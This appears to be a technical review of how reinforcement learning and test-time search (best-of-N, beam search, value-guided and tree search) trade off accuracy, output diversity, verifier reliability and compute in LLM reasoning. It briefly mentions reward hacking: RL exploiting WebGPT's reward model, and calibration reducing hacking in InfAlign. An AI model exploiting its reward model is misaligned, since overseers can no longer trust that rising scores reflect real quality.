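Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) estimates from the rollouts how much each problem could still add to pass@k, and skips those that could add almost nothing. The rationale is that one success in eight rollouts suggests a success rate near 1/8, at which pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on such a problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the policy.

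| Policy | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG kept most of the gain in single-answer accuracy without losing any of the base model's range. In these runs, GRPO fell behind the base model between four and eight attempts on MATH-500, and between eight and 16 on AIME, so the loss could affect even a modest search. Stopping training after five passes recovered part of the loss.

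Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of lost output diversity in a full training pipeline. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks by measuring how much 16 answers to each prompt differed in meaning.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change after fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Base variety kept |
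|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Fine-tuning the Think version on solutions from two other models removed most of the variety, and turning off its written reasoning didn't restore it. Part of the loss is harmless to a search, because a policy that stops writing wrong answers also becomes less varied. On MBPP, a programming test, 38% of the drop remained among correct answers, compared with 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. However, the team measured final answers, and two identical answers can come from different reasoning.

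How much variety training removes also depends on the training method and the difficulty of the task. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news. Its summaries scored 0.46 for variety in meaning after fine-tuning, 0.35 after GRPO, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), GRPO cut one measure of variety among correct answers from 0.59 to 0.38 on the easy GSM8K, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on the harder OlympiadBench.

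Other studies found benefits from training. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only answers that met a quality standard. Among these, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more, but they wrote so many more good answers that the number of distinct ones rose. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed ahead of their base models at every $k$ up to 16. Yue and colleagues saw most base models catch up only at larger $k$. The trained policy is therefore usually the better starting point for searches with a handful of candidates, but an earlier version may be better for searches with hundreds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests training that sharpens the policy on easy prompts and preserves variety on those it only sometimes solves.

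### Verifiers fitted to an older policy

The values that a value model should predict depend on the policy, so they change when training changes the policy. In the example, step A's value rises from 0.2 to 0.97 under the ideal policy at β = 0.2, but a value model fitted before training would still steer the search away from A. A verifier of correctness doesn't have this problem, because whether a step is valid doesn't depend on the policy, but it may make errors on kinds of text that the old policy rarely produced.

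Huang and colleagues' coverage measure, $C$, shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. If a verifier's mean squared error on the old policy's answers is $\varepsilon^2$, its average error on the new policy's answers is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is measured for the new policy. In the example, $C$ is 1.35 after one correct tilt and 2.21 after two. For a solution with ten such independent choices, $C$ is about 19 after one tilt and 2,800 after two. With $\varepsilon^2=0.01$, the bound on average error for that solution is 0.44 after one tilt and 5.3 after two. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 5.3 guarantees nothing, although an actual verifier may do far better than this worst case.

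There is little direct evidence that a poor fit does harm. Peng and colleagues state, without testing it, that fixed PRMs derived from tree search can't adapt as the policy shifts. The WebGPT team trained its reward model mainly on answers from imitation-trained and best-of-N policies, and suspected that this was one reason reinforcement learning exploited it more. In Feng and colleagues' TS-LLM experiment, refitting the value and outcome models added 0.14 to the new policy's reward with search. But the same refitted models added 0.26 to the original policy's reward, so the benefit probably came mostly from extra data. Setlur and colleagues' verifiers stayed fixed throughout training and still worked well.

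The obvious remedy is to retrain the verifier on fresh answers, as PRIME does in every round. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a verifier and a generator against each other. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses adversarial fine-tuning to make a reward model more conservative. On IMDB film reviews, the answers this model chose from 16 samples beat human ones 38.2% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary reward model. With 128 samples, the rates were closer, at 36.8% and 34.2%.

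### Learning from paths that a tree chose

Reinforcement learning uses samples from the policy to estimate how to update it. A tree search selects its paths differently, so treating those paths as samples from the policy biases the estimate.

For the three possible first steps, the correct expected change in each step's raw score is its probability times its advantage, or −0.13 for A, +0.08 for B and +0.05 for C. The earlier PPO-MCTS run on this problem visited B 49 times, A once and C never. If a program used those 50 visits as samples, with the policy's success rate of 0.42 as the baseline, the changes would be −0.17, +0.19 and −0.03. This update would make C, the best step, less likely, because raising B takes probability from every step the search didn't try.

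*Importance weights* correct the bias by multiplying each sample by $\pi/q$, where $\pi$ is its probability under the policy and $q$ is its probability under the search. If the search samples A, B and C equally often, the weights are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and the weighted average is right. Weighting cannot correct for steps that the search never visits.

The weights also add noise. Their variance in this case is 0.38 for one fork but about 24 for ten independent forks, because the ratios multiply. By the usual estimate, 256 weighted answers with ten forks carry about as much information as ten ordinary ones.

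Best-of-N is even worse in this respect. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give its output distribution as

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)=N\,\pi(y)\,u^{N-1},$$

where $u$ is the share of the policy's answers that $y$ beats. With N = 4, an answer better than only 10% of the others is 250 times rarer after selection, so it needs a weight of 250 on the few occasions when it appears. Under this formula, the variance is infinite for any N above 1. Developers can cap large weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

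Researchers can also design the tree to stay closer to the policy. TreeRL samples new endings from the policy but chooses the branching points by a separate rule. Even when every branch comes from the policy, a full tree has too many late steps. With eight candidates per turn, the third turn contains 512 of the 584 replies in the first three turns, or 88%. Peng and colleagues' dialogue method avoids this by using equally large groups at every turn. Fine-tuning on good answers found by search, as TS-LLM does, needs no importance weights because the goal is to copy the search, but the policy also learns to leave out what the search left out.

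### The KL penalty inside GRPO

A KL penalty could preserve variety for a later search, but GRPO complicates this. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation changes what training maximises. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO on average follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small rise in $p$ counts about five times as much on a problem the policy solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

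PPO can subtract the KL penalty from the reward. If GRPO does the same, it normalises the penalty along with the reward. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, and their log-probability ratios to the reference policy add up to 10, 20, 30 and 40. GRPO would normally learn nothing from this group. At β = 0.001, subtracting the penalty gives rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, which normalisation turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Any other positive β would give the same advantages, so the developer cannot control the penalty's strength in such groups. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, training with this version collapsed at all three model sizes.

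The usual GRPO implementation instead adds a separate penalty for each token to the training loss. This avoids the normalisation, but each penalty affects only its own token. An early token also determines what text can follow, so it should bear part of the later cost. The team's method, FRPO, keeps the ordinary GRPO advantage and then subtracts the future penalties:

$$\hat A_t=\hat A^{\text{GRPO}}-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j\mid s_j)}.$$

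For example, take three tokens with log ratios of 0, 2 and 3, a GRPO advantage of 1.22 and β = 0.1. Their new advantages are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.92. The first token is equally likely under the trained and reference policies, but its advantage still falls by 0.5 because of the unusual text it led to. PPO-style training also corrects advantages when a slightly older policy wrote the rollouts. This correction applies to FRPO's penalty because the penalty is part of the advantage, but it usually doesn't apply to a separate loss term.

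The table gives pass@16 averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, for base models from the Qwen3 family.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

FRPO clearly did best with the largest model, where it also kept the policy more varied and closer to the reference. The results for the smaller models were mixed, and the ordinary penalty did best at 4 billion parameters. Every trained policy in the table beat its base model at 16 attempts, which is further evidence that a loss of variety doesn't always outweigh better accuracy in a search of this size.

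### Training a policy for the search it will use

Ordinary RLHF optimises the average answer, while best-of-N uses only the best of N answers. Suppose one policy's answers always beat 70% of the reference policy's answers. Half of a second policy's answers beat 95% of them, and the other half beat only 20%. The first policy has the better average, 70% against 57.5%. With best-of-4 and a perfect scorer, the second averages about 90%, because all four of its answers are poor only once in 16 tries. The 2021 WebGPT paper suggested that reinforcement learning could optimise the selected answer directly.

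InfAlign does this by changing the reward. Balashankar and colleagues prove that some transformed reward always exists for which ordinary RLHF yields the best policy for a given search procedure. Finding it exactly is impractical for large models, so they use three steps:

1. **Calibrate.** The program samples 100 answers to each prompt from the reference policy and replaces an answer's reward with the share of these that it beats, $u$. With 100 samples, this share is within 14 percentage points of its true value at least 95% of the time.
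2. **Transform.** For best-of-4, the new reward is $e^{10u}$. Moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top then adds about 55 times as much reward as moving it from the 50th to the 60th.
3. **Train.** PPO maximises the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty.

Reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers to different prompts, so calibration puts the scores on the same scale. It also reduced reward hacking in the team's tests. For safety, the team used a transformation that concentrates on the worst answers, because an attacker can keep sampling until the model writes something harmful.

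With PaLM-2 S, a Google model from 2023, InfAlign raised the best-of-4 win rate against the reference policy by up to 3% on helpful dialogue and 8% on summaries, compared with the best other training method. The worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness rose by up to 5%. These win rates are based on a larger model's judgments, which matched human preferences only about 77% of the time. The transformations for best-of-2 and best-of-4 also beat the other methods with 32 samples, so developers don't need to know the exact number of samples in advance.

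When answers are simply right or wrong, training can target pass@k instead. Chen and colleagues give the slope of pass@k as $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of solving the problem in one sample. At $k=16$, the slope is 13.8 for a problem the policy solves 1% of the time and 0.0005 for one it solves half the time, so training focuses almost entirely on hard problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies how to estimate the updates for a related goal, the highest reward among K samples. However, a policy trained this way may give worse single answers when a product runs it without search.

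The experiments in InfAlign (Balashankar et al.) cover only selection among whole answers. A tree search also discards partial answers, so a policy trained for it would have to write a few excellent endings and also beginnings that the step verifier ranks correctly. InfAlign's general proof allows for such a procedure, but its practical transformations rely on a simple formula for the distribution of the selected answer, and tree search generally has no such formula.

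## What search still adds after reinforcement learning, and what it costs

After training a policy, a developer can use more computation to search over many candidate answers, let the model reason for longer within one answer, or train it further. All three can raise accuracy, and the dispute is over which raises it most for the same amount of computation. Extra samples still help a model trained to reason. A vote over 64 of DeepSeek-R1's answers solved about two more AIME problems out of 30 than a single answer did. But the vote used 64 times as much computation, and using that computation for longer reasoning or further training might have raised accuracy more.

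### What to count

Many papers compare methods by the number of tokens the policy writes. This leaves out the verifier, which may be as large as the policy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a review of the field, recommend estimating the cost of an answer as

$$C\approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}}+2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}}+C_{\text{verify}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the policy or the verifier, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the cost of exact checks such as running tests. They would report the waiting time separately.

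For example, compare best-of-16 with a beam search that keeps four partial answers and tries four extensions of each. Suppose every answer has ten steps of 100 tokens, the beam search starts with 16 candidate first steps, and the prompt is short enough to ignore.

| | Best-of-16 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written by the policy | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Verifier calls | 16 | 160 |
| Tokens read by the verifier, if it reuses its memory | 16,000 | 16,000 |
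| Tokens read by the verifier, if it starts over each time | 16,000 | 88,000 |
| Pauses for scoring | 1 | 10 |

By the usual measure, beam search and best-of-16 use the same amount of compute. But if the verifier is as large as the policy and reprocesses each partial answer from the beginning, beam search uses 3.25 times as much compute as best-of-16. The gap widens if the verifier generates reasoning before each verdict. At 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, verification adds 80,000 generated tokens to beam search and 8,000 to best-of-16.

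Reusing stored results saves computation here, as it does in TreePO. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes ETS, a method that removes redundant branches and shares stored results among the rest. The survey rates the computation required as medium for best-of-N and beam search and high for MCTS.

The ranking can change again when methods are compared by delay. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with a majority vote over shorter answers, using a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but voting reached it up to 1.6 times faster because the model generated the answers in parallel. Beam search loses part of this speed advantage because it has to wait for the verifier after every step.

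### When beam search beat best-of-N

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using PaLM 2-S*, a Google model that predates current reasoning models. With a small budget, beam search was clearly better. As the budget grew towards 256 answers, its lead shrank, and it often fell behind best-of-N.

The team then sorted the problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. Beam search got worse on the two easiest groups as the budget grew, but consistently beat best-of-N on the next two. No method made much progress on the hardest group. This is probably because the policy already solves easy problems often, so stronger optimisation mostly amplifies the verifier's errors, while on harder problems it needs guidance to reach a correct answer at all. Some searches ended in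 repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. A third method, which wrote up to three further steps before scoring each candidate, generally did worst for the compute it used, even though looking ahead should have made the scores more accurate.

Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 answers. However, this fourfold reduction doesn't count the extra verifier calls or the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty, which are 128 times as many as the 16 answers.

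Snell and colleagues also asked when search is a better investment than a larger model. A model with $M$ times as many parameters costs $M$ times as much to train and to run. If a developer keeps the small model and spends the same total on decoding, each answer can use

$$M+\frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times as much computation, where $R$ is the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number it saw in pretraining. For a model 14 times larger, this is 258 times as much at $R=0.16$, 63 times at $R=0.79$ and only 16 times at $R=22$. Search was usually the better choice on easy and medium problems when $R$ was low. The larger model was usually better on hard problems or when $R$ was high. The calculation concerns pretraining, but the same trade-off applies to reinforcement learning.

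Later work with PRMs found similar results. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search generated many more tokens than best-of-N without beating it, and that the verifier became less reliable deeper into a solution. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) reports that with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, and a budget of 64, beam search solved 53.0% of MATH-500 problems and best-of-N solved 65.8%. A search with a penalty against over-optimisation solved 70.2% using the same kind of step scores, so poor results from one beam search don't rule out PRM-guided search in general.

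Some search methods don't benefit from a larger token budget. Mahila and Maurya (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested a method that merges branches with similar meanings. It found candidate solutions quickly but then ran out of paths to explore, however many tokens remained. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) redesigns AlphaZero-style search so that accuracy on GSM8K rises with the token budget.

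### How accurate the verifier must be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) controlled the verifier's accuracy directly. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and small Python programs, and simulated a verifier that had access to the correct result but inverted its score with a chosen probability. Tree search did worse than re-ranking (best-of-N with five samples) when the verifier's accuracy was 80% or lower, and began to do better at about 90%.

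One reason is that the search scores each step by its best completion. Suppose a step has five completions, all wrong, and the verifier independently has a 10% chance of accepting each one. The chance that it accepts at least one is 41%, or 67% if the error rate is 20%. This risk recurs at every step the search scores, whereas a similar risk arises only once in re-ranking.

The team also tested real verifiers on Spider, a set of database questions. Without search or re-ranking, CodeLlama-13B answered 62.3% of them correctly. The second column shows how often each verifier scored a correct query above a wrong one.

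| Verifier | Accuracy on pairs | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown each query's result | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, shown each query's result | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Running the queries made the verifiers much better, but re-ranking still did at least as well as tree search with every real verifier tested. On a harder database test, tree search took 263 to 405 seconds per question, compared with 16 to 24 for re-ranking.

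The 90% figure is a rough guide. For the simulated verifiers, accuracy meant the chance that a single score was right, which differs from accuracy in comparing pairs. GPT-4 Turbo reached 93.8% on pairs of GSM8K programs, but the team left it out of the full search experiments because of its cost. Current verifiers are much stronger, but developers also use them on longer and harder problems.

### How many samples training saves

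Reinforcement learning and search can partly replace each other. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained on outcome rewards. For Qwen2.5-7B, it measured pass@k on MATH-500 for both versions, using the same 24 decoding methods. With one, two or four answers per problem, the trained model scored higher for all 24 methods. The base model matched or beat it for two of the methods at eight answers per problem and for 13 of them at 16.

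They then let the base model use a different decoding method or a larger budget than the trained one. The number of answers it needed roughly followed

$$N_{\text{base}}\approx\alpha\,N_{\text{RL}}^{\beta}.$$

If α = 4 and β = 0.5, the base model needs four answers to match one from the trained model, but only 16 to match 16 from the trained model. On MATH-500, β was below 1, so the benefit of training shrank as the number of answers grew. On GPQA, a set of science questions, and IFEval, β was close to 1, so the benefit lasted. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule predicted the trained model's scores to within about 3.4 percentage points on average.

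This favours training for a product that gives one answer per question. The trained model doesn't need extra samples or a verifier to choose among them, whereas pass@k scores assume a perfect verifier. The experiments used one training recipe and at most 16 answers, so longer training could give a different result.

### Value-guided search on reasoning models

DeepSeek objected to PRMs partly because general reasoning has no obvious steps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this problem by searching over blocks of 4,096 tokens. They cut solutions to 45,000 mathematics problems at random points, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish each solution, and trained a value model of the same size to predict whether the finished answer would be correct, wrong or incomplete. The training used 2.5 million examples but no step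 labels.

The search generates two alternatives for the next block of each partial answer and keeps the ones with the highest values. It then takes a weighted vote among the finished answers, with each answer's weight proportional to its value. The table shows the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on R1's solutions, on 120 problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions.

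| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 19.4% |
| Majority vote over 256 answers | 39.7% |
| Vote over 256 answers, weighted by value | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search with a budget of 256, then a weighted vote | 45.7% |
| At least one of 256 answers correct | 63.9% |

Plain voting accounted for 20 of the 26 points gained over a single answer, weighting for 3.5, and search for only 2.5, or about three problems. The value model contributed to the search itself, because accuracy fell when the program chose blocks at random. But smaller blocks worked worse and answers were limited to 16,384 tokens, so the best version made at most four choices per answer, which is much coarser than checking every step.

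Search's advantage over majority voting was also smaller for the largest model. With 128 answers from the 7-billion-parameter version, search scored 56.4% and majority voting 50.5%. With 64 answers from the 14-billion-parameter version, search scored 61.0% and voting 59.6%, and on AIME 2025 voting scored seven points higher than search. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning was too different from the value model's training data, in which the smallest model had written all the endings.

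They estimate that search needed 50% to 96% less computation than majority voting to reach the same accuracy, with the largest savings at the highest accuracies, where voting levels off. However, they count each value-model call as if the model read one token, when it has to read the whole block. By their count, writing a full answer of 16,384 tokens takes 49 trillion operations and the value model adds only 12 billion, but reading those tokens once would take the value model another 49 trillion. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this correction doubles the computation for search, which eliminates a saving of 50% but reduces one of 96% only to 92%. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, it would add about 11%. A model also reads faster than it writes, so the delay would grow proportionally less than the number of operations.

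The team also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy further with PPO for 2,250 steps, rewarding only correct answers, then used the same value model to guide its search. Search still beat both plain and weighted voting, even though the value model had learned from an earlier policy. This is good evidence that search and reinforcement learning can add to each other in mathematics.

### Tree search against an uninterrupted agent

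With Lean, researchers can compare search with letting the model work longer, without relying on a learned verifier to judge the proofs. Yao's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), tested GPT-5.4 on 423 tasks that required writing code and proving that it met a specification. Each method could call the model up to 50 times. In the baseline, one agent searched Lean's mathematical library, submitted proofs, read the error messages and continued with its full history. It solved 95.0% of the tasks.

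The first tree search branched on partial proofs. A parent agent sent several helpers with different advice, each for up to five turns, and chose which partial proof to extend. This solved only 67.8%. New helpers didn't have the earlier helpers' library searches and often repeated them, making 11.5 searches per submission in the first round, compared with 5.3 for the uninterrupted agent. When the tree kept each helper's whole history instead, the search solved 81.8%. Letting new branches inherit an earlier helper's history raised this to 88.2%.

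The results on the hardest group, 62 tasks involving arithmetic on very large numbers, show where the uninterrupted agent pulled ahead:

| Model calls | Uninterrupted agent | Final tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| 30 | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| 40 | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| 50 | 87.1% | 72.6% |

Tree search led by only two tasks early on. At 50 calls the agent led by nine, even though both methods used about 140,000 tokens per task. Yao suggests that branching helps when a proof needs a different approach, but interrupts the long series of corrections the hardest proofs need. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the two methods were nearly level overall, at 57.0% for the agent and 54.8% for search.

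Yao counts each token once and assumes that rereading stored text is free. If every turn added 3,000 tokens, a 50-turn history would contain 150,000 tokens, but the model would reread 3.7 million over the whole run. Even at a tenth of the normal price per token, rereading would cost more than twice as much as the new tokens. Ten separate five-turn histories would require rereading only 300,000 tokens. A system that included the cost of rereading would therefore favour shorter branches, provided they didn't repeat too much work.

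### Conversation and writing

Wei and colleagues report that MCTS methods often gain 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, on tasks with reliable checks such as mathematics and programming. But greedy decoding produces only one answer, so these figures don't show that tree search beats other uses of the same computation. Wei and colleagues also find that search brings little benefit for the computation it uses when the verifier's scores barely track correctness, when problems are short or easy, and when checking uses most of the available computation. In the studies they reviewed, using 20% to 30% of the computation for evaluation worked well. In the beam search example above, a verifier a third of the policy's size would use 25% of the computation if it reused its memory.

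In experiments on open-ended writing, search usually gave only marginal improvements over strong decoding methods. The earlier chatbot results fit this, since PPO-MCTS raised the reward only slightly and best-of-64 beat a beam search of similar size when GPT-4 judged the outputs. These experiments used older models and few human judgements, so they don't rule out larger gains now.

Value-guided search may also work poorly for writing because it chooses the final answer by vote. A program can count how many math solutions reach the same answer, but two good essays seldom match. The program could instead choose the answer with the highest value, but when Wang and colleagues did this in mathematics, search no longer had the same advantage. Search also delays a chatbot's replies, because the chatbot can't show a sentence that the search may later discard.

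### A fair comparison

The most useful test would start from one current reasoning model and give every method the same total compute budget, covering both training and use. One method would train the model further with reinforcement learning on outcome rewards. The others would leave the model unchanged and use longer reasoning, a vote over sampled answers weighted by a verifier, or tree search with the same verifier. Comparing the last two would show what search adds beyond the verifier's scoring. Researchers would count every token the verifier reads or writes toward the budget, and repeat the comparison with equal waiting times.

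The total compute used by search depends as much on the number of questions as on the compute spent on each one. If further training takes 3,000 GPU hours and raises accuracy as much as a search that adds one GPU minute per question, search uses less compute for up to 180,000 questions, and training uses less after that. This assumes that the developer already has a verifier. Training the value model of Wang and colleagues took about 3,070 GPU hours, not counting the compute used to produce its data, so a developer who needed a new one would use less compute by training the policy instead, even for a small number of questions.

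The test should use new problems of known difficulty, because the best method can differ between easy and hard ones. It should also include conversation and writing tasks, where people compare answers without knowing which method produced them. For those tasks, best-of-N would have to replace the weighted vote.
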